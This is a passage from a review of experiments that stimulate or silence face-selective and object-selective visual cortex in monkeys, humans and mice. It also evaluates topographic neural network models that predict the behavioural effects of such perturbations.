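Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, tested face detection, the task face cells seem best suited to. They silenced a middle face patch with muscimol while monkeys searched natural scenes. The monkeys became worse at detecting faces but not bodies or other objects, and silencing tissue outside the patch did not impair face detection. This is better evidence of specificity than the experiment on male and female faces, which included no task without faces, but its strength depends on whether the other detection tasks were about as hard as face detection.

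Monkeys with a silenced face patch can still find faces easily when the task is less demanding. In *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces*, Azadi, Lopez and colleagues (2024) let two monkeys look freely at each photograph for 10 seconds. After a muscimol injection into the middle face patch of one hemisphere, the monkeys looked at faces as quickly as before and spent as much time on them. An impairment like the one in the search task could easily have gone unnoticed, because the faces stayed on the screen for so long and the other hemisphere was intact.

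Silencing changed where the monkeys looked within a face. After the larger of two doses, they spent 1.4 and 1.0 seconds more on the eye on the injected side than on the other eye, relative to their usual habits. Azadi and colleagues attribute this to the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons serve. Eyes strongly activate face cells, and this activity normally helps to draw the gaze towards them. Silencing the cells in the right hemisphere would weaken the pull of an eye on the left, so the monkey would keep looking at the one on the right.

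Injections outside the patch had no significant effect in one monkey and a weaker effect of 0.4 seconds in the other. The researchers found no change in how the monkeys looked at other objects but could not rule one out. They could average results over many faces by aligning the eyes and mouths, but could not do this for a mixture of objects and plants.

### One patch's selectivity depends on others

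The patches are connected, so silencing one can change activity in the others. In *Bidirectional and parallel relationships in macaque face circuit*, Liu, Behrmann and colleagues (2022) injected muscimol to silence two middle and two anterior face patches, singly and in pairs. They then scanned two monkeys with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen, while the monkeys viewed faces and objects.

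| Patches silenced | Response to faces elsewhere in the same hemisphere | Response to objects elsewhere in the same hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Both middle patches | lower in both anterior patches | lower in both anterior patches |
| Both anterior patches | lower in both middle patches | no significant change in the middle patches |

The anterior patches rely on the middle patches for their responses to both faces and objects. The anterior patches also send signals back, which make the middle patches more face-selective by strengthening only their response to faces. A face-selectivity score measured in a middle patch therefore depends partly on neurons elsewhere.

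This makes the behavioural experiments harder to interpret, because some of the deficit after muscimol in a middle patch could come from anterior patches that have lost their input. The drug had little consistent effect on patches in the other hemisphere and no significant effect on nearby object-selective regions, so it did not disrupt the whole of IT. Liu and colleagues did not measure behaviour. Their injections into the middle patches covered only about half of the targeted tissue, so one patch may influence another more than they observed.

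### Silencing IT during object recognition

Most of IT lies outside the face patches, and many of its neurons have preferences that are hard to name. In *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) used muscimol to silence one small region at a time while monkeys distinguished between two objects on each trial. Each session mixed different pairs of objects, so the researchers could compare many judgements under the same injection.

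Silencing a region made it harder to tell some pairs of objects apart but spared other pairs. The deficits appeared mainly when the objects were in the half of the visual field opposite the silenced region. The pattern of deficits differed between regions, but was more similar for regions closer together. How well a region's neurons distinguished two objects partly predicted how much silencing it impaired the judgement between them.

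This supports the idea that each task depends on the neurons that carry the relevant information. It also suggests why selectivity for a category can be a poor predictor of causal importance. A region might respond equally to bears and elephants on average and still help tell a bear from a car.

Using a network model to choose the image or site for stimulating or silencing inferior temporal (IT) cortex extends this approach to neurons whose preferences have no name, because the model can make predictions about them too.

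### What patients report

Unlike monkeys, people can describe how stimulation changes the way a face looks. As with the recordings of concept cells, these descriptions come from epilepsy patients who already have electrodes in place. In 2012 Parvizi and colleagues stimulated two face-selective regions of one man's fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the temporal lobe. The face of the person in front of him seemed to change into someone else's. Sham stimulation, which he believed was real, had no such effect.

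In 2017, Schalk and colleagues reported that when they stimulated face-selective sites, their patient saw parts of faces on whatever he was looking at, including a box and a ball. This comes closer to what Barlow's fourth dogma predicts than the distortion of a real face does, because the patient saw facial features where there was no face. A distorted face shows only that the current disturbed something that face perception needs.

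Both reports concern one patient and a few sites, so they provide little evidence about how often stimulating a face-selective site has such effects. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) stimulated 52 fusiform sites in a group of patients. The patients looked at a face and said whether it stayed the same or became distorted.

| Part of the fusiform gyrus | Face-selective sites that distorted faces | Other sites that distorted faces |
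|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 6 of 17 | 3 of 14 |
| Middle | 0 of 7 | 0 of 14 |
| Both | 6 of 24 (25%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |

A site's selectivity only weakly predicted whether stimulating it had an effect. Patients noticed nothing when three quarters of the face-selective sites were stimulated, and with so few sites, a difference between 25% and 11% could easily arise by chance. Position was a better predictor, because all nine effective sites were in the posterior part.

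The three effective sites that were not face-selective lay next to ones that were, and Schrouff and colleagues think the current reached these neighbours. If so, the results fit the idea that stimulation has an effect only when it reaches a face-selective site in the posterior part. But this does not explain why stimulating 11 of the 17 face-selective sites there had no effect. Which hemisphere was stimulated may be part of the explanation, since the distortions came only from stimulating the right side, except in one left-handed patient.

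One patient had three face-selective sites about a centimetre apart. When current passed through one of them, he reported that a face "wiggled a little bit" or turned into a cartoon, and he sometimes saw a face while his eyes were closed. Stimulating the other two by themselves had no effect, although their neurons also preferred faces.

Schrouff and colleagues call their stimulation results anecdotal. Limited time and equipment kept them from using a controlled task with many trials and stimulation timed to the picture. Sham stimulation produced no distortions, which makes it less likely that patients reported distortions only because they expected them. But asking patients whether a face looks distorted may miss subtler changes, such as being slightly worse at telling people apart, so a site with no reported effect may still contribute to face perception. It also can't show whether a house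 would have looked distorted too, so a site where stimulation distorts faces may not be specific to them.

### Pictures of an induced percept

Arash Afraz and his colleagues have developed a way for monkeys to give something closer to a description. It builds on experiments that Azadi and colleagues published in 2023, in which monkeys learned to report whether a brief pulse of light had activated neurons in their IT. The monkeys detected the pulse when it was delivered to cortex that a virus had made sensitive to light, but not when it was delivered to untreated cortex. Their performance depended on the picture they were looking at and was worst when the screen was blank. This suggests that they noticed a change in how the picture looked, rather than an object that appeared independently of it.

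Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, then searched for pictures that monkeys would mistake for stimulation. Each trial began with a natural-looking picture, the seed, which changed slightly for 150 milliseconds and then changed back. On a random half of the trials, light activated about a cubic millimetre of IT during the change. The monkey earned a drink only if it correctly reported whether the light had been on.

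A false alarm is a trial without light on which the monkey reports light. When the changing pictures were new to the monkeys, false alarms rose from 8% in one animal and 5% in the other to almost 40% in both, while the share of light pulses they missed stayed the same. The monkeys evidently confused a visible change with the effect of the light, which is good evidence that the effect is visual. Within a day they learned to tell the two apart.

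The researchers used the remaining false alarms to guide the search:

1. An image generator makes hundreds of random alterations of a seed.
2. The monkey does the detection task with all of them, and a second program finds the alterations that caused the most false alarms without causing more misses.
3. The generator produces variations on those alterations, and the monkey sees them mixed with many new random ones.
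4. The process repeats until the monkey reports light on at least 60% of the trials that show one family of pictures without light.

The best picture in that family is called a perceptogram. The researchers completed 32 such searches at seven sites in two monkeys, each requiring 30,000 to 50,000 trials. On trials without light, the monkeys mistook the perceptograms for stimulation 70% of the time on average, compared with about 3% to 6% for random alterations. They did this even though they missed out on a drink with each mistake.

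The 70% is probably somewhat too high, because the search stopped when a family did well and a family could pass after as few as 12 presentations. A family with a true rate of 50% would have about a one in five chance of reaching 60% in 12 presentations. But chance cannot explain the main result, because even the best families scored far lower than the perceptograms when the researchers assigned the false alarms to pictures at random. Repeating a whole search for the same seed and site produced a similar picture, and brighter light produced perceptograms that differed more from their seeds.

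Perceptograms from the same site had no obvious common element. If activating a site always produced its preferred feature, an arrangement called a labelled line, they should have shared that feature. About 82% of the object labels that an object-recognition program assigned to a perceptogram were already present in its seed. The remaining labels overlapped no more among perceptograms from the same site than among those from different sites. The effect of stimulating a site therefore depended heavily on what the monkey was already looking at.

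Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that their results do not fit labelled lines, which is reasonable if the label is supposed to be an object or a part of one. The conclusion is less certain for simpler features, because every perceptogram from a site might share a curve or texture without changing the labels that the program assigns. The light arrays also could not record neural activity, so nobody knows what the stimulated neurons preferred. Comparing preference and percept directly would require measuring both at the same site, ideally in a face patch, where the preference is easiest to establish.

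### Face patches and general shape signals

These experiments are relevant to two accounts of what a face patch does. One is that its neurons analyse faces and later areas use their output only for that purpose. The other is that its neurons signal general shape properties that many objects have to some degree, and happen to respond most strongly to faces.

Vinken and colleagues (2023) argued for the second account in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*. They analysed how neurons in and around face patches responded to hundreds of objects. Each neuron's pattern of responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Neural networks trained to recognise objects in general captured this relationship better than networks trained on faces. Vinken and colleagues therefore describe each such neuron by a direction in a space of object properties, with faces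 far along it and apples, perhaps, part of the way along.

Recordings cannot show how later areas use the neurons, and the perturbation experiments provide evidence for both accounts. Moeller and colleagues found that stimulating a face patch affected judgements of apples, which the second account predicts and the first does not. But stimulation did not affect judgements of many other objects, and silencing a face patch impaired the detection of faces but not of bodies or objects. In *Altered Perceptions*, a Caltech press release about the stimulation study, senior author Doris Tsao says the results suggest "a hybrid" of specialised networks and one general network.

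The second account seems more likely to be right about what the neurons signal, since it explains both the responses to objects and the effects on judgements of apples. But this doesn't show that monkeys need face patches to recognise apples. Stimulation activates neurons that an apple might normally excite only weakly, and Moeller and colleagues also changed judgements of objects that did not excite the patch at all. The detection experiment doesn't show it either, because a monkey can find an object in a scene without knowing its exact shape.

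Silencing a face patch while monkeys tell apart very similar round objects would be a better test. The first account predicts no deficit, while the second predicts a deficit that is larger for pairs of objects that the patch's neurons distinguish well, as in the experiments of Rajalingham and DiCarlo. Researchers would need to match these judgements in difficulty to judgements about faces, and run enough trials to detect a loss of only a point or two.

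## How few neurons can change behaviour

Electrodes and drugs act on clusters of neurons, but two other methods let experimenters drive a single cell, or a few cells of their choice.

### Driving chosen cells

In the first method, the experimenter places the tip of a fine glass pipette next to or inside one cell and passes about a thousandth of the current used in MT. That cell fires a train of spikes, which the experimenter can count. But the experimenter can drive only one cell at a time and usually loses it before long.

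The second method, two-photon optogenetics, uses neurons that carry two added proteins. One glows when the cell is active, and the other makes the cell fire when light strikes it. This second protein has to absorb two infrared photons almost at once, which happens only where the laser is tightly focused. A hologram splits the beam to strike dozens of chosen cells at once. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) found that, in their system, a cell's response fell by half if the beam missed it by 5 µm sideways or 20 µm in depth.

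Because the first protein shows activity, the experimenter can measure what each cell responds to most strongly before deciding which cells to drive. In a worked example in *All-optical interrogation of neural circuits in behaving mice*, researchers move one of a mouse's whiskers, record the responses in the matching patch of cortex, and divide the cells there into groups of 50 for stimulation. Aiming at individual cells is essential in rodents because, as *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* explains, the rodent visual cortex has no columns, and cells that respond to different stimuli are mixed together.

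### One cell at a time

In 2004 Brecht and colleagues used a pipette to stimulate single pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, in the part of a rat's motor cortex that controls the whiskers. A train of spikes in one cell could set off a long series of small whisker movements. Stimulating a single cell in layer 5, which sends much of the cortex's output to the rest of the brain, could reset the rhythm of whisking, and stimulating one in layer 6 could start a bout of whisking.

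Houweling and Brecht (2008) tested whether rats can detect the stimulation of a single cell in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They trained rats to lick in response to weak microstimulation of this area, then stimulated single cells there. Because rats sometimes lick without stimulation, they compared the response rate with that on "catch" trials, which had none. On average, stimulating one cell raised the response rate by about 5 percentage points.

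This average comes from many cells because an effect of that size is very hard to establish in a single cell. If a rat responds on 20% of catch trials and 25% of stimulation trials, an experimenter needs about 1,100 trials of each kind for an 80% chance of a significant result.

The effect also varied greatly between cells. Driving cells that seemed to be excitatory made the rats slightly more likely to respond, while driving cells that seemed to be inhibitory had stronger and less consistent effects. Dalgleish and colleagues reviewed this and later single-cell studies, and note that many neurons had no effect and that the most potent were mainly fast-spiking cells, which are probably inhibitory. Such cells usually have broader tuning than the excitatory cells around them, but each contacts many neighbours. Whether an animal notices that a cell has fired may therefore depend more on the cell's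 connections than on its tuning.

### The number a mouse can detect

Dalgleish and colleagues taught mice to lick when light activated neurons in layer 2/3, the upper part of the barrel cortex. They began by shining light broadly over the area and gradually dimming it, then switched to two-photon stimulation of 200 chosen cells, and finally varied the number from 200 down to 5. Only about half of the targeted cells responded, so they counted the cells that became active rather than the cells they had targeted.

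The response rate rose along a steep S-shaped curve. It was 10% of the way from its minimum to its maximum at about 14 active neurons, halfway at about 22, and 90% of the way at about 37. Near the middle of the curve, each extra neuron raised the chance of a lick by about 5 percentage points. For comparison, the superficial layers of the patch of cortex serving one whisker contain roughly 2,000 neurons.

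Dalgleish and colleagues call 14 neurons the perceptual threshold, but that number depends on the response rate used to define the threshold. In an earlier stage of training, the mice licked on 11% of catch trials and on 88% of trials with 200 targets. With those rates as the minimum and maximum, mice would lick on only about 19% of trials when 14 neurons were activated. The number also changes with practice. In a related test with small groups of cells, the response rate rose from 17% in one session to 28% in the next, whether or not the researchers stimulated the same cells again.

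An excess of 8 points from 14 neurons is not far above the 5 points that Houweling and Brecht got from one. But the curve falls so steeply that a single cell should have no measurable effect if the curve keeps its shape for smaller numbers. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the single-cell studies mostly stimulated layer 5 neurons, used rats and different training, and got their strongest effects from inhibitory cells, which Dalgleish and colleagues did not target.

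None of these experiments tests selectivity. Dalgleish and colleagues chose cells for how clearly they carried the light-sensitive protein, regardless of which stimuli the cells preferred, and rewarded the mice for noticing the stimulation of any of them.

### Cells chosen by what they prefer

*Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (Marshel, Kim and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test of whether a cell's preference matters. The researchers trained seven mice to lick for moving stripes of one orientation and to hold back for stripes at right angles to it. For each orientation, they picked out about 40 V1 cells that preferred it and, as a control, a randomly chosen group of the same size.

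In one session type, the researchers activated a group of neurons while showing faint stripes of the matching orientation. Activating the tuned groups helped the mice tell the stripes apart. After several such sessions, the researchers activated the groups with no stripes on the screen. All six mice trained this way could tell the tuned groups apart within two sessions, but only one of the six could tell the random groups apart immediately afterwards. Over the following weeks, five mice averaged 89% correct with tuned groups alone, about the same as their 91% with real stripes.

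Marshel and colleagues paired the random groups with stripes and rewarded the mice just as they did for the tuned groups, so training alone does not explain the difference. Unequal stimulation might explain part of it, because in three mice they checked, the light activated a larger share of the cells in the tuned groups than in the random ones.

The mice's performance levelled off at about 20 driven cells. Layer 5 cells were more effective than the same number of layer 2/3 cells, which fits Dalgleish and colleagues' explanation of the single-cell results. The two most sensitive mice could distinguish groups of two layer 5 cells. That finding is fragile, since it comes from 24 trials in one mouse and 23 in the other, with p-values just under 0.04. No mouse could reliably distinguish single cells.

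Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, also changed behaviour by driving two cells, in a similar task with stripes. The stripes that were the cue to lick reliably activated a group of about 14 of the recorded neurons. Driving two cells from this group improved performance when the stripes were faint. Driving them could also trigger licking with no stripes at all, but only if the rest of the group became active too, so the two cells were not sufficient on their own.

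According to *Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior*, most such studies select cells by their average response and drive 10 to 30 of them. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues instead chose those two cells by using a statistical model to find cells that both predicted the stimulus well and had strong links to others in the group, inferred from which cells tended to fire together. Because they selected for both properties, the result can't separate the effect of a cell's preference from the effect of its connections.

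Driving non-selective cells made the mice worse in Carrillo-Reid and colleagues' test, but the stripes had high contrast, so performance was already good and had little room to improve. In *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, Russell, Fişek and colleagues (2024) found that driving V1 cells with similar preferences helped mice detect faint patterns but made them worse at detecting strong ones. Both effects appeared only while the mice were highly engaged in the task. Part of the harm that Carrillo-Reid and colleagues saw might therefore come from the high contrast rather than the cells' lack of selectivity.

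In 2020 Robinson and colleagues extended this approach to the hippocampus, where "place cells" fire when an animal is at a particular location. Mice ran along a virtual track and licked for a reward at one location. Activating a small number of place cells that represented the reward site led the mice to lick at the wrong place, as if they had reached the site. Activating place cells that represented the start of the track did not have this effect. Both groups of cells were selective for location, so the difference can be attributed to which location they represented.

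### What the neighbours do

A driven cell also changes the activity of other cells. In the three-unit model, adding activity δ to unit i moved the decision by the unit's readout weight times δ. When the units are connected, the change becomes

$$\Delta D = w_i\,\delta + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j\,\Delta r_j$$

where Δr_j is the resulting change in the activity of unit j. Suppose that a cell with a weight of 1 fires 10 extra spikes, and that 20 neighbours with the same weight each fire half a spike fewer as a result. The two terms cancel, and the cell seems to have no influence on the decision although the readout uses it fully.

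In 2019 Chettih and Harvey stimulated single cells in mouse V1 and found that activity in the surrounding cells fell on average, most of all in cells with similar tuning to the stimulated cell. In the barrel cortex, Dalgleish and colleagues found that the more cells they stimulated, the more of the surrounding cells they suppressed. The mice's behavioural responses nevertheless followed the number of stimulated cells, and suppression did not reliably predict them.

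Other experiments have found the opposite effect. In Marshel and colleagues' mice, driving a group of cells with the same preference excited other cells that shared it, and larger groups excited more of them. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (2026) reports that spikes in one V1 pyramidal cell set off rapid, widespread excitation in mice that were resting quietly with nothing to look at. In *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (2025), driving small groups of V1 cells suppressed the other cells on average. But when the driven cells responded to illusory contours (edges that people see although nothing is drawn there), the suppression followed a brief activation of cells that respond to the same images.

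Differences in the number of cells stimulated probably explain some of the disagreement. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) reports that using light to activate V1 cells with a shared preference has opposite effects on similarly tuned neighbours, depending on how many cells are activated. What the animal is doing may also matter. Dividing the effect of stimulating 30 cells by 30 is therefore not a valid way to estimate the effect of one cell.

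### Noticing stimulation and seeing stripes

A mouse that licks when light activates its cortex has detected something, but need not have felt a touch or seen a pattern. Training can also make an animal far more sensitive to artificial activity. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* describes an experiment by Ni and Maunsell in which monkeys at first needed about 50 µA to detect stimulation of their visual cortex, but only 5 µA after a few thousand trials. As they improved, they became worse at detecting real patterns at the corresponding place in the visual field. Training had evidently changed how their brains used activity in that area, so a threshold measured afterwards may be a poor guide to ordinary vision.

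Marshel and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the animal had to tell two groups of cells apart, but it isn't conclusive. Three of the seven mice eventually learned to distinguish the random groups, which had no visual meaning to begin with. A mouse could in principle learn to distinguish the tuned groups in the same arbitrary way.

The best evidence against this comes from cells the researchers had never activated before. When Marshel and colleagues moved to a slightly different depth and chose new tuned groups, all three mice they tested responded correctly within one or two sessions. A fourth mouse did so without ever having seen stripes while the new cells were active. Mice trained on random groups could not transfer what they had learned to new random groups. The tuned groups must therefore have had something in common that the rest of the brain could respond to, and the obvious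 candidate is their shared preference.

Recordings support this reading. Activity in cells that the light did not hit followed a similar course whether the mouse saw stripes or the researchers stimulated the matching group. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (2026) describes a related test, in which a decoder trained only on responses to real stripes could classify the activity that stimulation produced with no picture present. Marshel and colleagues conclude that stimulating each tuned group evoked something closer to that group's own stripes than to the other ones. The evidence does not show more than this, because the mouse had only two answers to choose from, and a mouse that saw a vague smear with a slight tilt would score just as well as one that saw stripes.

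### Silencing one cell

All these experiments add activity, so they test whether cells are sufficient in context. They leave open whether any single tuned cell in the cortex is necessary, even in the weak sense.

Redundancy makes it nearly impossible to tell from accuracy whether a single cell affects behaviour. Suppressing a whole cluster of face cells lowered monkeys' accuracy by only 2 percentage points. If silencing one cell lowered accuracy from 80% to 79.9%, an experimenter would need about 2.5 million trials with the cell silenced and another 2.5 million without silencing to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. It is more realistic to silence a few dozen cells with the same preference and compare the result with silencing equally active cells that prefer something else.

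*Testing the role of spontaneous activity in visuospatial perception with patterned optogenetics* (Takahashi, Pontes Quero and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned test at a coarser scale, which will use light to silence the parts of a mouse's V1 that do not respond to the pictures the mouse is judging. On most accounts, silencing a cell that is already silent should change nothing. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of a network and not just to its activity, predicts that the mouse will lose the ability to judge the position of pictures on the affected side. The published protocol contains only pilot recordings, which suggest that a plain grey background keeps the unresponsive cells almost silent.

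## Network models that predict the effects of perturbing cortex

A selectivity score can suggest which way stimulation will shift an animal's choices, but not by how much. The size of the shift also depends on how many neurons the current reaches, which stimuli those neurons prefer, how strongly later stages weight their output and how hard the judgement is.

Suppose a current adds 10 spikes to each of 100 neurons, and the readout gives neurons that prefer faces a weight of 1 and all others a weight of −1. The decision signal moves towards "face" by 800 if 90 of the neurons prefer faces, but by only 100 if 55 do. The neuron at the electrode tip could have the same d′ in both cases.

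To predict the size of a perturbation's effect, a model needs three things besides the tuning of its units: a position for each unit on a simulated cortical sheet, a rule for how the perturbation changes activity at each distance from the electrode, and a readout that turns activity into a choice. An ordinary image classifier has a readout, but its units have no positions on such a sheet, so it can't be used to work out which units a current would reach.

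### Topographic networks

A topographic network supplies the positions. Before training, the researchers assign each unit a fixed place on a two-dimensional sheet. They then train the network on its usual task with an added term, the spatial loss, that penalises it when neighbouring units respond differently. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, used this form for each layer:

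$$SL = 1 - \mathrm{Corr}(r, D), \qquad D_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d_{ij}}$$

Here r lists the response similarity r_ij for each sampled pair of units, which is the correlation between the two units' activations across images. D is the matching list of closeness values, and d_ij is the distance between units i and j. If the units in three pairs are 1, 3 and 9 steps apart and their responses correlate at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, similarity falls with distance almost exactly as D does, and the loss is close to 0. Reversing the order of the correlations raises the loss to about 1.9.

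The units can't move, so training has to change their weights until neighbours respond alike. The spatial loss has no term for faces, but units that respond to faces have similar responses, so they end up side by side in something like a face patch.

### Driving and suppressing groups of units

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a much larger network in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that takes in video, sound and text, and arranged the units of all its layers on one continuous sheet. They then trained it further with a spatial loss on 4,364 videos captioned by the original model. The resulting network, Topo-Omni, developed regions that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or objects.

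To perturb a region, the researchers first calculated a direction for its category, which is the difference between the units' average activity for that category and their average activity for all the others:

$$v_c = \bar{a}_c - \bar{a}_{\text{not } c}$$

They then added a multiple of this direction to the chosen units' activity to drive them, or subtracted it to suppress them. When they drove 15% of the face-selective units, the model identified nearly every stimulus as a face. Driving the body, scene and object regions had similar but much weaker effects. Suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in the model's image-processing component reduced accuracy on faces almost to zero but had little effect on accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the regions for the other categories left face identification almost intact.

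These effects are far larger than those of removing single units from image classifiers, and redundancy probably explains much of the difference. A group's preference can therefore be a good guide to what the group does, as it was in the earlier lesions of similarly tuned groups, even if selectivity scores are poor predictors of which single units matter most.

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the face units are both necessary and sufficient for face perception in the model. The driving experiment supports sufficiency in context. The case for necessity is weaker, because subtracting a direction shifts the units' activity rather than simply removing a signal. If a unit averages 3 for faces and 1 for everything else, the direction's value for that unit is 2. Subtracting it once lowers the unit's average response to faces to 1, the same as for non-faces. Subtracting it twice lowers that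 response to −1, below the unit's usual response to anything else.

Accuracy on each category also can't show whether the model lost information about faces or became biased against answering "face". A model with only this bias would score near zero on faces and as well as before on everything else, which is the pattern they found. Fixing the units at their mean activations and counting how often the model wrongly reports a face would help distinguish the two explanations.

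The strong effects may not depend on topography either. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that researchers can also find and perturb selective units in ordinary networks. Topography places these units close enough together that a local perturbation, such as a current, can reach many of them at once.

### Published experiments on IT as a test

In *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions*, Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024) tested whether a topographic network could reproduce the results of earlier experiments in monkeys. They wrote perturbation modules for microstimulation, muscimol and suppression by light. Each module converts the experimental settings, such as the amount of muscimol, into a change in activity across the network's sheet of units. They set the modules' parameters from measurements of how each method affects neurons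 and did not adjust anything to fit the monkeys' behaviour.

They turned four studies into five tests. Two were the stimulation studies of face categorisation and face identity, and the third was Rajalingham and DiCarlo's muscimol study of object recognition. The fourth was Afraz and colleagues' study of male and female faces, which supplied two tests because it used both light and muscimol. The model passed a test if it reproduced the study's main qualitative finding for pictures in the half of the visual field opposite the perturbed hemisphere.

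The topographic network passed all five tests, while a network trained only to classify, with its units scattered at random over the sheet, passed one. In a random layout, a simulated current stimulates units with unrelated preferences, whose effects tend to cancel.

The comparison is good evidence that the model needs clustering, but beyond that it's an easy test to pass. Several of the findings are essentially that perturbing face-selective sites changes judgements about faces. Someone could have predicted those without a network, knowing only which sites preferred faces. The model can also pass without getting the size of an effect right.

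### Choosing where to stimulate a monkey

Mehrer and colleagues went further by making predictions before the experiment. Two macaques had Utah arrays (grids of electrodes) implanted in IT. The researchers wanted to find the electrode and pictures for which stimulation would change the monkey's choices most.

The researchers first matched the model to each animal. They recorded each monkey's responses to 4,000 computer-generated images two to four days before stimulation. They had trained 43 topographic networks on various sets of photographs, and they tested how well each network's deepest layer predicted the responses of each array. The best pairing of network and array explained 27% of the variance in one monkey and 19% in the other. The researchers then slid and rotated a simulated array over the network's sheet until the responses at its 64 sites matched those at the monkey's 64 electrodes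 as closely as possible, which paired every electrode with a place in the model.

The researchers then made pictures for each site. They fitted a linear map between the activity recorded in IT and the 512 numbers that control an image generator. In the map, they raised or lowered one site's activity by up to five standard deviations, held the other sites fixed, and generated the resulting pictures. This gave a sequence of seven versions of an image, from the least to the most effective at driving the site. They ranked the sequences by how steadily and reliably each one changed the targeted site's response.

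The third step was to simulate stimulation. The change in a unit's firing at distance d from the electrode was

$$\Delta r(d) = \min\left(r_{base} + \gamma f,\; r_{max}\right)\, e^{-d/\lambda(I)}$$

where r_base is a baseline of 30 spikes per second, f is the number of pulses per second, and γ converts pulses into extra spikes. The cap, r_max, is 200 spikes per second. The distance λ over which the effect fades grows with the current I. If γf is 120, the change is 150 spikes per second at the electrode, about 55 at a distance of λ and about 7 at 3λ. As written, the formula counts the baseline as part of the change, so it would give 30 extra spikes per second at the electrode even with no pulses.

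The formula can also only raise activity, whereas real stimulation often suppresses some of the surrounding cells.

The model chose between the first and last pictures of a sequence by picking the one whose response was more similar to its response to a sample picture. Because the model gives the same answer every time, the researchers averaged over 30 sequences for each site to get a smooth psychometric curve. The predicted effect was the change in the area under that curve when they switched on the simulated current.

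Finally, they tested the monkeys on the combinations of site and sequence with the largest predicted effects. A sample picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the monkey then looked at whichever end of the sequence resembled it more. On a random half of trials, one electrode delivered 50 µA for 200 milliseconds, starting 75 milliseconds after the sample appeared.

### What the monkeys did

In the first experiment, combinations with larger predicted shifts tended to produce larger real ones. The correlation was 0.58 in one monkey (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.89), 0.53 in the other (0.16 to 0.85) and 0.53 in the pooled data (p = 0.0012). The estimates are imprecise because there were so few data points; the p-values imply about 34 combinations in all. A correlation of 0.53 accounts for about 28% of the variation.

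The model also tended to overestimate the effects. The monkeys' average shift in this experiment did not differ significantly from zero, although the researchers had picked the combinations that should have worked best. Predictions can be too large and still correlate well with the real shifts, because correlation ignores scale. If a model predicts shifts of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 and the real ones are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, the correlation is perfect, yet every prediction is wrong by at least 0.8 and one has the wrong sign. The model could help to rank sites before an experiment, but it does not yet reliably predict the size or direction of a monkey's shift.

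In the second experiment, the researchers allowed the chosen electrodes to be closer together, to get more candidates. They tested only one monkey, at nine sites, because the signals from the other monkey's implants had become too poor. This time the average shift was in the predicted direction (one-sided p = 0.043). A one-sided test is reasonable for a directional prediction, but a two-sided test would give about 0.09.

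The model no longer predicted which sites would have larger effects. The published paper reports only "p > 0.05", but the preprint of the same title, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), reports a correlation of 0.09. With about nine sites, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the first experiment. Mehrer and colleagues attribute it to the declining signals, which is plausible because a site's match to the model depends on those signals. They can't repeat the test in these animals because the implants have come out.

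Each experiment therefore succeeded on one of its two measures and failed on the other, as the researchers acknowledge. They call the work a proof of principle, which is about right. Only the second experiment supports the claim in the paper's title that the method "steers" behaviour.

The researchers also used an image generator to visualize how simulated stimulation changed the model's activity. Stimulating a face-selective site turned a cat's tail into a second face, enlarged a bear's face and changed a fruit into a human face. The pictures resemble what the patient described seeing, facial features on a box and a ball. But the simulated current was 1,000 µA, 20 times what the monkeys received, and the pictures show the model's activity, not anything a monkey saw.

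### Whether the model beats selectivity alone

A network model is useful for predicting the effects of perturbing cortex only if it does better than a simple rule, such as expecting larger effects at more selective sites. None of the main comparisons tests this. Schrimpf and colleagues compared their model with a random layout. Mehrer and colleagues compared theirs with shuffled data, and list a random choice of sites and pictures as a baseline they still need to run, but that baseline would be easier to beat than the selectivity rule.

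The second experiment can't settle the question, because the predicted direction came from the site's tuning. Each sequence ran from pictures that evoked weak responses at the site to pictures that evoked strong ones. Anyone who expects stimulation to act like the preferred stimulus, as it usually did in MT, would have predicted without a network that the shift would be towards the strong end.

Only the correlation in the first experiment could show that the network adds something. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky's face experiment found a higher correlation, 0.64, between d′ and the size of the shift. That doesn't mean d′ is the better predictor, because their sites varied widely in selectivity, while Mehrer and colleagues tested only combinations that already looked promising.

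A fairer check would ask how much of the correlation remains after allowing for selectivity. If m is the model's prediction, b the monkey's shift and s the selectivity score, the partial correlation is

$$r_{mb \cdot s} = \frac{r_{mb} - r_{ms}\,r_{sb}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ms}^2)(1 - r_{sb}^2)}}$$

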